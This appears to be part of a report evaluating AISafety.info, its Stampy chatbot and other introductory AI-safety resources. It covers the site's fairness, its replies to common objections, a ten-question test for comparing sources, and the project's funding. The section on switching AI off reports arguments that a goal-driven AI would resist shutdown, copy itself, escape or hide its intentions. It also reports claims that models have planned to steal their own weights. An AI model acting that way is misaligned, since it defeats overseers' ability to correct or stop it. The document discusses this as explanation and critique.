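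*A case for AI safety* only partly meets the site's aim of mentioning all the major positions. According to the summary at the top, experts "argue over" whether people will lose control of AI. One short paragraph near the end covers dissent. Some people think human-level AI is many decades away, and others expect to control it like any other technology. The next paragraph refers to a "growing consensus among experts".

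The article's evidence for that consensus is a list of worried people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, and the heads of several AI companies. It names nobody who disagrees. The list shows that the concern is not fringe, a more modest claim made in the same section, but it cannot establish how many researchers share it. Editors would need a survey for that. They could start with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), for which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate.

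Besides leaving out the sceptics, the site gives an account of the danger that some people who take extinction seriously reject. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI gets out of control. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also argues that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

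The site focuses on AI that does not do what its designers intended, and *A case for AI safety* leaves out the danger Nielsen describes. A newcomer who isn't convinced that machines would turn on us could leave thinking the subject is far-fetched. A paragraph explaining that some researchers worry more about what people would do with AI systems would help, without extending the site's scope.

In its 2023 funding application, the team admitted that the field's common views might be wrong or might end up advertising AI. The second may already have happened. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the "doomer" canon of writing about AI risk inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. The site now describes OpenAI as one of the companies racing towards that risk. It is hard to know how much this one influence mattered, and the project's answers did not exist when OpenAI began,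 but better explanations of the danger would not necessarily avoid this effect.

Readers who look for counterarguments can find them on the site. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* links to a separate document of arguments that AI safety might be less important. It also links to other people's introductions and warns that some are more than five years old. A homepage link to the counterarguments would reach more of the people who need them.

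### Two replies to objections

Most newcomers will probably ask at some point why people couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off. According to the forum post *Can't we just unplug it?*, this was one of the main questions from officials at the UK's Foreign Office when they invited the writer to discuss AI. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns on AI policy, and the poll didn't measure how well people understood the issue. But people who want a guaranteed off switch need to know whether anyone can provide one.

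AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* explains that an AI with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. It compares the AI to a parent who would resist being killed, even without caring about their own life, because their child needs them. The comparison is easy to follow and shows that the AI's reason doesn't depend on fearing death.

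But the reply depends on the AI being capable enough to resist shutdown, and the main text does not explain how it would resist. Only a footnote mentions that it might copy itself, escape through the internet or hide its intentions. Readers who imagine they could just unplug the machine need these details most. Another footnote acknowledges that some modern language models arguably do accept correction, and that the hard case is a powerful AI pursuing a goal. Without that footnote, a newcomer might conclude that today's chatbots would resist being shut down. Moving both footnotes into the main text would fix most of these problems.

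MIRI's *Can we just pull the plug?* starts with the people who would have to do it. Today's AIs run in company data centres, and companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. MIRI adds that companies have seen models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the test was contrived. This reply doesn't depend on assumptions about what a future AI wants, so a sceptical beginner may find it easier to accept. However, MIRI treats the companies' reasons as excuses, and a contrived test may be a poor guide to ordinary use. The two replies would work better together.

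The second objection is that something other than intelligence limits power. In its article on why AI could far exceed human ability, AISafety.info mentions people who think that determination or courage matters more to human success. It replies that the processes that improve an AI's intelligence could improve those traits too. This answers the objection as the article states it, but a harder version is that power is also limited by things outside the mind. Scientists have to wait for experiments, builders need materials, and generals need soldiers who obey. Making an AI more determined would not remove these limits.

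Supporters of the site's view could reply that an AI might run many experiments at once, learn more from each one, or persuade people to act for it. Critics could respond that some experiments cannot be hurried and that people may refuse. The article doesn't need to settle this dispute, but a newcomer who has thought of the harder version of the objection will notice that it is missing and may trust the other replies less. The article could link to a separate page on it.

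### A written answer, Stampy or a general assistant

In 2026, a beginner can read one of the site's articles, ask Stampy's chatbot, or ask a general assistant that can search the web. People were already arguing about these choices in the discussion of the 2023 LessWrong prize. One reader there preferred curated information to a chatbot, partly because they wanted something to send to other people. A curated page suits that purpose because the sender can read it first and know what the other person will see.

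Another participant thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would need no special preparation to beat any custom bot if it could read enough text at once. The participant thought the only other worthwhile option was a small model that people could run on their own computers, and saw little value in anything in between, which is where Stampy's bot falls. At the time, however, visitors would have had to pay for GPT-4. Someone else wanted fewer education projects, all using the same terms, so that beginners would not have to learn several vocabularies. That would make the subject easier to learn, but it would also make it harder for newcomers to discover that people disagree about how to frame it.

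A reader considering a similar tool for another project later commented on the December 2023 announcement of Stampy's chatbot, asking whether other tools had replaced it. The team does not appear to have replied. General assistants that search the web now do much of what made Stampy's bot unusual at the start, since they also find passages, write an answer from them and add links. They now differ mainly in the texts they search. Stampy searches writing that volunteers chose for its relevance to alignment, with the biases of that choice, while a general assistant may cite anything from a peer-reviewed paper to a company's advertisement.

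For a common question, the written answer is probably the best place to start, because someone has reviewed it and everyone sees the same text. However, it can't respond to a reader's objections and may be out of date. Stampy is good for finding out what alignment researchers have written about a specialised idea, but poor for finding out what their critics think. A general assistant should do better on recent events and opposing views, if the beginner asks for them.

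For example, a beginner might ask whether today's AI could escape human control. The International AI Safety Report (2026), published in February with advice from a panel that includes nominees of more than 30 countries, covers this question. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. An assistant that finds the report can give this finding and its date, whereas an article written in 2023 would include it only if an editor had updated the article.

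The same summary mentions evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust automated answers too readily. These risks apply to Stampy as much as to a general assistant. An article can also mislead a passive reader, but one correction fixes it for everyone.

If people increasingly ask AI assistants their questions, the site could still matter as a source that the assistants find and cite. The AISafety.info team would then have even less reason to judge its work by visitor numbers, because an assistant can use an article without sending anyone to the site. Dark Visitors puts referrals from AI chat and search at 0.05% of all human visits to the websites it tracks. Others are also still writing answers by hand, including MIRI, which has published online answers to common questions on each chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer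 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### A test with ten questions

A reader can compare the three in an afternoon with the help of three people who know little about AI safety and one who knows it well. The questions should sound like a newcomer's. Most of these come from forum threads, the Foreign Office visit or the site's homepage:

1. If AI gets too dangerous, can't we just unplug it?
2. How exactly would an AI destroy the world?
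3. Could making today's chatbots smarter be enough to cause human extinction?
4. When will AI be as capable as people?
5. Do most AI researchers think AI could kill everyone?
6. Isn't the real danger what people will do with AI?
7. If we align AI with human values, whose values should they be?
8. Are AIs conscious?
9. Could any AI that exists today escape human control?
10. What can I do about this if I'm not a programmer?

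Each answer gets up to two points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of ten points per answer and 100 per source.

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The first attempt leads to an answer to this question | The newcomer has to rephrase the question or open several pages | No answer, or an answer to a different question |
| Understanding | The newcomer can explain the answer and the main reason for it without looking | The newcomer remembers the conclusion but not the reason | The newcomer gets the conclusion wrong |
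| Checking | A source supports the most important factual claim with the same certainty | The source supports a weaker claim | No source, or one that doesn't support the claim |
| Fairness | The answer explains the best opposing view and names or links to someone who holds it | The answer mentions disagreement without explaining it or naming anyone | The answer presents a disputed view as settled |
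| Next step | The answer leads to something specific that suits this person | The answer gives a general list | Nothing |

For question 10, the fairness points depend on whether the answer has anything useful for someone who remains unconvinced.

*A case for AI safety*, judged as an answer to question 5, would get one point for fairness because it mentions dissenting voices but names none. It would also get one point for checking, because the statement signed by many of the listed experts supports the claim that prominent people are worried but not the claim of a growing consensus. A newcomer would have to give the scores for finding and understanding.

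Nobody should answer the same question from two sources, because what they learn from the first will help them with the second. The following order prevents that and tests every source on all ten questions:

| | Questions 1–4 | Questions 5–7 | Questions 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First newcomer | Written answer | Stampy | General assistant |
| Second newcomer | Stampy | General assistant | Written answer |
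| Third newcomer | General assistant | Written answer | Stampy |

When testing the written answers, newcomers should search the site or browse its list of questions without using the chatbot. When testing Stampy or the assistant, they should start a new conversation for each question and turn off any feature that remembers earlier conversations. The organiser should note when Stampy returns one of the editors' articles, because the score then partly reflects the editors' writing. The person who knows the subject should mark the newcomers' explanations without knowing which source they used.

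One bad answer can lower a source's total by ten points, so a gap of less than about ten between two totals means little, and even larger gaps may reflect differences between the three newcomers. The totals for each criterion, out of 20, are more useful. A source that gets 18 for understanding and 4 for checking explains things clearly, but a beginner shouldn't trust it on its own. The organiser should keep the answers and record the date and the name of the assistant's model, because the developers may replace the model before anyone repeats the test.

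## Paying for and staffing the work

Volunteers built the site's software, maintained the collection of sources the chatbot uses and wrote the early answers. In 2023 the team reported about $100,000 in grants, all of it to pay for more writing and editing.

### Who did which work

| Work | Who did it in 2023 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Volunteers and distillation fellows | Fellows only |
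| Editing and reviewing | Trusted volunteers and fellows, led by Steven Kaas | Fellows; Kaas's terms are not public |
| Software | Volunteer developers | None |
| Dataset upkeep | Volunteers | None known |
| Coordination | The community manager plex, among others | Not public |

In its 2023 application on Manifund, the team wrote that it had applied to the funding programme Lightspeed Grants for money to pay a development team, and that this bid "has not been accepted". That could mean the bid was rejected or was still under review. The team also wanted to hire a chief executive to direct the developers if it raised enough money.

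Without that money, the software depended on people's spare time. At the soft launch, AISafety.info had planned a redesign but had nobody to lead it, and asked whether a reader would. It expected all its plans to depend on "available funding and volunteer time".

Paying writers before developers was a reasonable choice. A writer can produce useful, finished answers within a few weeks, whereas a developer hired for three months spends part of that time learning the code and then leaves others to maintain the changes. The drawback is that every new answer depended on a site that nobody was paid to fix.

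### The distillation fellowships

Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens (SHfHS) funded the first fellowship after its representative, Rick Schwall, approached the team. AI Safety Info advertised up to five places at $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants had until 6 March 2023 to show their ability by writing and improving answers, and the editors published their first list of new work a month later. The fellowship therefore probably ran from about March to June.

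A fellow working 40 hours a week for the three months would earn $7,500, or a little over $14 an hour. The fellows in the second round were remote contractors, who usually have to cover their own insurance and payroll taxes. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on existential risk, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees for this reason. By that rule, $2,500 a month is equivalent to an employee's wage of roughly $1,800 to $2,100 a month. The pay might suit a student or someone living in a cheap city, but an experienced researcher could earn much more elsewhere.

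The team chose fellows mainly by their work. In the first round it looked for consistently good answers, useful feedback to other writers and help with running the project, such as organising group sessions. It measured the feedback partly through EigenKarma votes. Judging people by this work is a better test of an editor than a CV, and the project kept the answers whether or not it hired the writer. But the project asked people to work unpaid for a chance at a modest wage, which favours applicants with free time and savings.

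AISafety.info scheduled the second fellowship for 3 July to 2 October 2023, with the same pay and "at least five spots". It also expected to be able to offer part-time places. According to the Manifund application, the fellows worked in a group of five to ten people.

### The write-a-thon

To recruit for the second fellowship, the team held a write-a-thon with Apart Research, which runs weekend research events on AI safety. It took place from 16 to 18 June 2023 on Discord and Gather, a website where participants move around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby. Kaas was online throughout to run the event and answer questions. People who could not make that weekend could write on any three consecutive days beforehand.

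The four best entries would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry drawn at random would win $200. The total of $2,200 was less than one fellow's monthly pay. The random prize gave beginners a reason to enter even if they had no chance against stronger writers.

The fellowship's application form asked people to rank the other participants they would most like to work with. Each entry had one person in charge, so without the rankings, help from others might have gone uncredited. The rankings would also have shown the organisers who was good to work with, which they could not learn from the finished articles.

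The team wrote both the announcement and the guide before the event, so neither shows how many people took part or how many of their articles reached the site. The write-a-thon was clearly a cheap way to find fellows. It may also have been a cheap way to produce answers, depending on how much editing the entries needed.

### What an answer cost

By the time of its Manifund application, the team had received about $46,000 from SHfHS and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for fellowships. Paying five fellows $2,500 a month for three months cost $37,500, so the grants would cover two such fellowships with about $25,000 left over. The team did not publish a breakdown, so the remaining money may have gone on extra fellows, prizes, Kaas's time or administration.

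Dividing $100,000 by the 280 answers that were live at the soft launch gives a rough cost of $357 per answer. Volunteers had written some of those answers before the first fellowship, whose announcement already mentioned "a good amount of seed content". If the fellows produced only half of the 280, the cost per answer would double to $714. But they also improved older answers and worked on unpublished drafts. If their work on drafts was worth another 100 finished answers on top of the 280, the cost would fall to $263.

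The calculation also leaves out the unpaid time of developers, reviewers and people giving feedback. It counts a one-paragraph definition the same as a long survey of forecasts, and it may include money the team had not yet spent, since the second fellowship ran until October.

A similar project would do better to budget for editors' time. Two fellowships of five people provide about 130 weeks of full-time work. Even if the fellows had written all 280 answers and done nothing else, they would have averaged only about two a week each. Someone who budgets for an answer a day because most are only a few paragraphs long will run out of money early.

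### The grants that followed

According to the Manifund application, Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for an additional fellowship, enough for ten full places. The team had also just applied to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder in the field. The outcome of that application is unclear, and neither of the project's Every.org donation pages mentions a grant from Open Philanthropy.

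The Lightspeed offer grew to $99,000, according to a list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). The fund organises grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and its list includes Lightspeed's awards because he was the main donor to both. The $99,000 is listed under "Stampy's AI Safety Info", with $75,000 of it in a first batch. A separate entry lists $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", all in the second batch, with no stated purpose. This could be the bid for developers, approved late, or money for Miles's own work.

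The Long-Term Future Fund made two more grants that partly concerned the site. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes both grants and the fund managers' doubts about them. One gave Miles $121,575, including a one-year stipend of $71,000 and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. It funded his videos, podcast appearances, advice to researchers and online community as well as the FAQ. The report praises the videos, which typically get 100,000 to 200,000 views, but rates his other projects as less successful. The manager who investigated the grant still thought those projects were worth funding.

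The other grant, of $99,330, went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that had built, maintained or worked closely with about 15 projects, including AISafety.info. Of this, $66,000 was to pay the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff for a year. Bryce Robertson, who was already working on these projects full-time as a volunteer, hoped to move into a paid role. One fund manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it closely doubted that it was good enough. Some worried that the group was taking on too much, and that its work might give newcomers a poor impression of the field. The managers voted, and the grant narrowly qualified under the fund's usual practice of backing a project when one manager is very keen on it.

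Funding was also hard to get in these years. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. On 3 July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. Its standards were strictest around September, just before the soft launch. A rejection that year did not necessarily mean a project was bad.

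In 2024 the site again received support under its own name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $47,000 for AI Safety Info, with $60,000 in brackets. The larger figure is a speculation grant, which the fund awards before its evaluators have compared all the applicants. If the evaluators later recommend less than the speculation grant, the project keeps the larger amount, so AI Safety Info got $60,000.

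| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | about $46,000 | Fellowship |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | about $54,000 | Fellowship |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $99,000 | Another fellowship, at least for the first $75,000 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | General support |

The four grants add up to about $259,000, not counting the "Miles AI Safety Info" entry and the two grants that covered many projects at once. The Lightspeed and 2024 figures come from lists of planned grants, so the project may have received slightly different amounts.

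Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development but does not list the site. The announcement includes most, but not all, of the fund's recommendations, and the project may not have applied. Some of the $91,000 may have helped the site indirectly.

AISafety.info does not appear among the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle of Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which records money that Manifund lets chosen experts give away. One of these experts, Gavin Leech, grouped AISafety.info with three other projects that bring newcomers into the field and remarked that three of the four struggled to get money from institutions, without specifying which three. He made the remark while giving $5,000 to Apart Research, AISafety.info's write-a-thon partner, which was running an urgent appeal and raised $135,000.

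### Keep Stampy Alive

When grants ran short, the team asked the public for donations on Every.org, under the name Stampy's AI Safety Info. The team wrote that it usually spent about $12,000 a month but was then spending $6,000 with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months. At $6,000 a month the money would have lasted more than six months, so the team was asking donors to fund a return to its usual spending.

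The appeal is undated but most likely from 2025. It was online by 15 February 2026. If the team had spent $12,000 a month from March 2023, the $259,000 in the table would have run out around the end of 2024, or about August 2025 with the unexplained $97,000 added. The appeal also lists a video with Miles as unfinished, and in January 2025 the team was still asking for comments on a script for a forthcoming Miles video. The date is uncertain because spending surely varied and the two videos may not be the same.

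The February copy of the donation page for Stampy's AI Safety Info shows $375 from five supporters. By 17 May the total had reached $395, about two days' spending for the skeleton crew. One supporter was Richard Schwall, probably the Rick Schwall who funded the first fellowship. He praised Miles's videos and called Stampy "promising, also".

The appeal gave strangers little reason to donate. It listed work in progress and several new ideas, including short videos, translations and outreach events, but it included no readership figures, budget or example of someone the site had helped. The team also did not explain what would happen to the existing answers if the money didn't arrive. The plans mentioned writing more articles but not revising old ones, so a donor who valued the FAQ could not tell whether a gift would keep it up to date.

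The project was still active in March 2026, at least a month after the appeal went up. No later statement about its finances has turned up, so it is not clear whether another funder provided money or the remaining people kept working for less pay.

### A programme that nearly closed

AI Safety Camp, the research programme where the chatbot's collection of texts began, has been through a similar funding crisis, though it is not a reference work and its organisers are paid. One of its appeals had raised $6,000 towards a minimum of $15,000, with little time left. The organisers warned that they would take other jobs, and that reassembling a team would be much harder even if funding returned. In the case for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp argued that restarting a programme costs more than keeping it going.

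AI Safety Camp survived, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes $200,000 for it, $110,000 of which it would receive only if it attracted other donations. In April 2026 the camp had raised $20,000 towards a goal of $110,000 on Every.org, where Stampy had raised $395.

Two differences probably helped the camp. Its organisers reported at least 43 jobs taken by former participants, ten organisations they had started and $1.4 million in grants to their projects. These are the organisers' own figures, and some of those people would have found work in the field anyway, but donors can at least judge them. AISafety.info has no comparable figures, because FAQ readers do not enrol and seldom report back. The camp's donors also knew that their gifts would bring in more money from a larger funder.

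The argument about restarting applies only partly to AISafety.info. If the project paused, its 300 answers would stay online and many of its definitions would remain correct for years, while a paused camp offers nothing until it resumes. Restarting work on the software and the chatbot would be harder, because few people know how they work. If those people leave, a successor will have to learn the code before fixing anything.

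### What volunteers can keep going

Keeping the written answers online is the easiest job for volunteers, because the text is stored in ordinary documents and the pages need little work once the software runs. But somebody must renew the domain name, pay small bills and notice when the site breaks, and a volunteer who has lost interest may do none of these. Alignment Ecosystem Development's 2024 grant paid for AI safety domain names, so this work has sometimes been funded. Putting the accounts in an organisation's name and giving two people access would remove most of the risk.

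Volunteers can also correct mistakes, since any reader can suggest a change to an answer. Unpaid forum readers noticed that survey figures were missing from the timelines answer. But readers mostly report what they happen to notice, and a suggestion takes effect only when an editor accepts it. Newcomers are the least likely to object to an outdated forecast, because it looks to them like any other number.

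Volunteers can realistically write occasional new answers too. The four Norwegian students wrote for the site to learn about alignment, and others may do so because they enjoy explaining things. But without direction, volunteers will tend to write about what interests them. One answer dated February 2026 is about representation theorems, which few newcomers will ask about. Every new page also adds to the number that someone has to check.

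### What seems to need pay

Regular review is the strongest candidate for paid work. If an editor spent two hours a year on each of 300 answers, the 600 hours would cost about $8,700 at the fellows' hourly rate, less than the project usually spends in a month. The best argument against paying is that twelve volunteers could do the same amount of work by each giving an hour a week. But someone would have to divide up the answers, remind the volunteers and settle disagreements, and checking old pages is less appealing than writing new ones. The out-of-date forecasts in the timelines answer suggest that this work is easily neglected.

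Even a funded team will let old answers go out of date if it works on videos and a better chatbot instead of reviewing them. It would be sensible to have one part-time editor whose main duty is review. Alignment Ecosystem Development's grant allowed about $52,800 a year for each full-time post, so a half-time editor on those terms would cost $26,400. That would pay for about 1,000 hours a year, enough to check every answer and deal with readers' suggestions.

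A redesign also seems to need paid staff, because it takes long stretches of work and someone with the authority to make decisions. In 2023 the team had plans and several willing developers, but no one to lead the work. Volunteers can produce a working site, since they built the original interface and search, but the whole system took them about three years, and visitors at the soft launch still found the page confusing. By March 2026 the homepage was much simpler. It is not public who did that work or whether they were paid. A project with little money could avoid the problem by using a standard website template, but it would lose special features such as questions that expand in place.

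The chatbot needs the most continuous attention. The companies that supply its models change them, each generated answer costs a small fee, and the software has to keep collecting new writing. Faults can also go unnoticed. One reviewer found the error in the conversation summaries by watching two months of *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, many of which showed the developers' own tests. Few volunteers will review recordings every month, and updates to the collection already depend mainly on one person.

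Three students built AlignmentSearch in a few weeks when a $5,000 prize was on offer. Language models have since made programming much faster, so a volunteer could probably rebuild the chatbot in a weekend. Someone would still need to check its answers the following year, because a newcomer cannot tell a neglected chatbot from a maintained one. A team that cannot pay for that checking could turn off the generated answers and have the search box return only the human-written ones.
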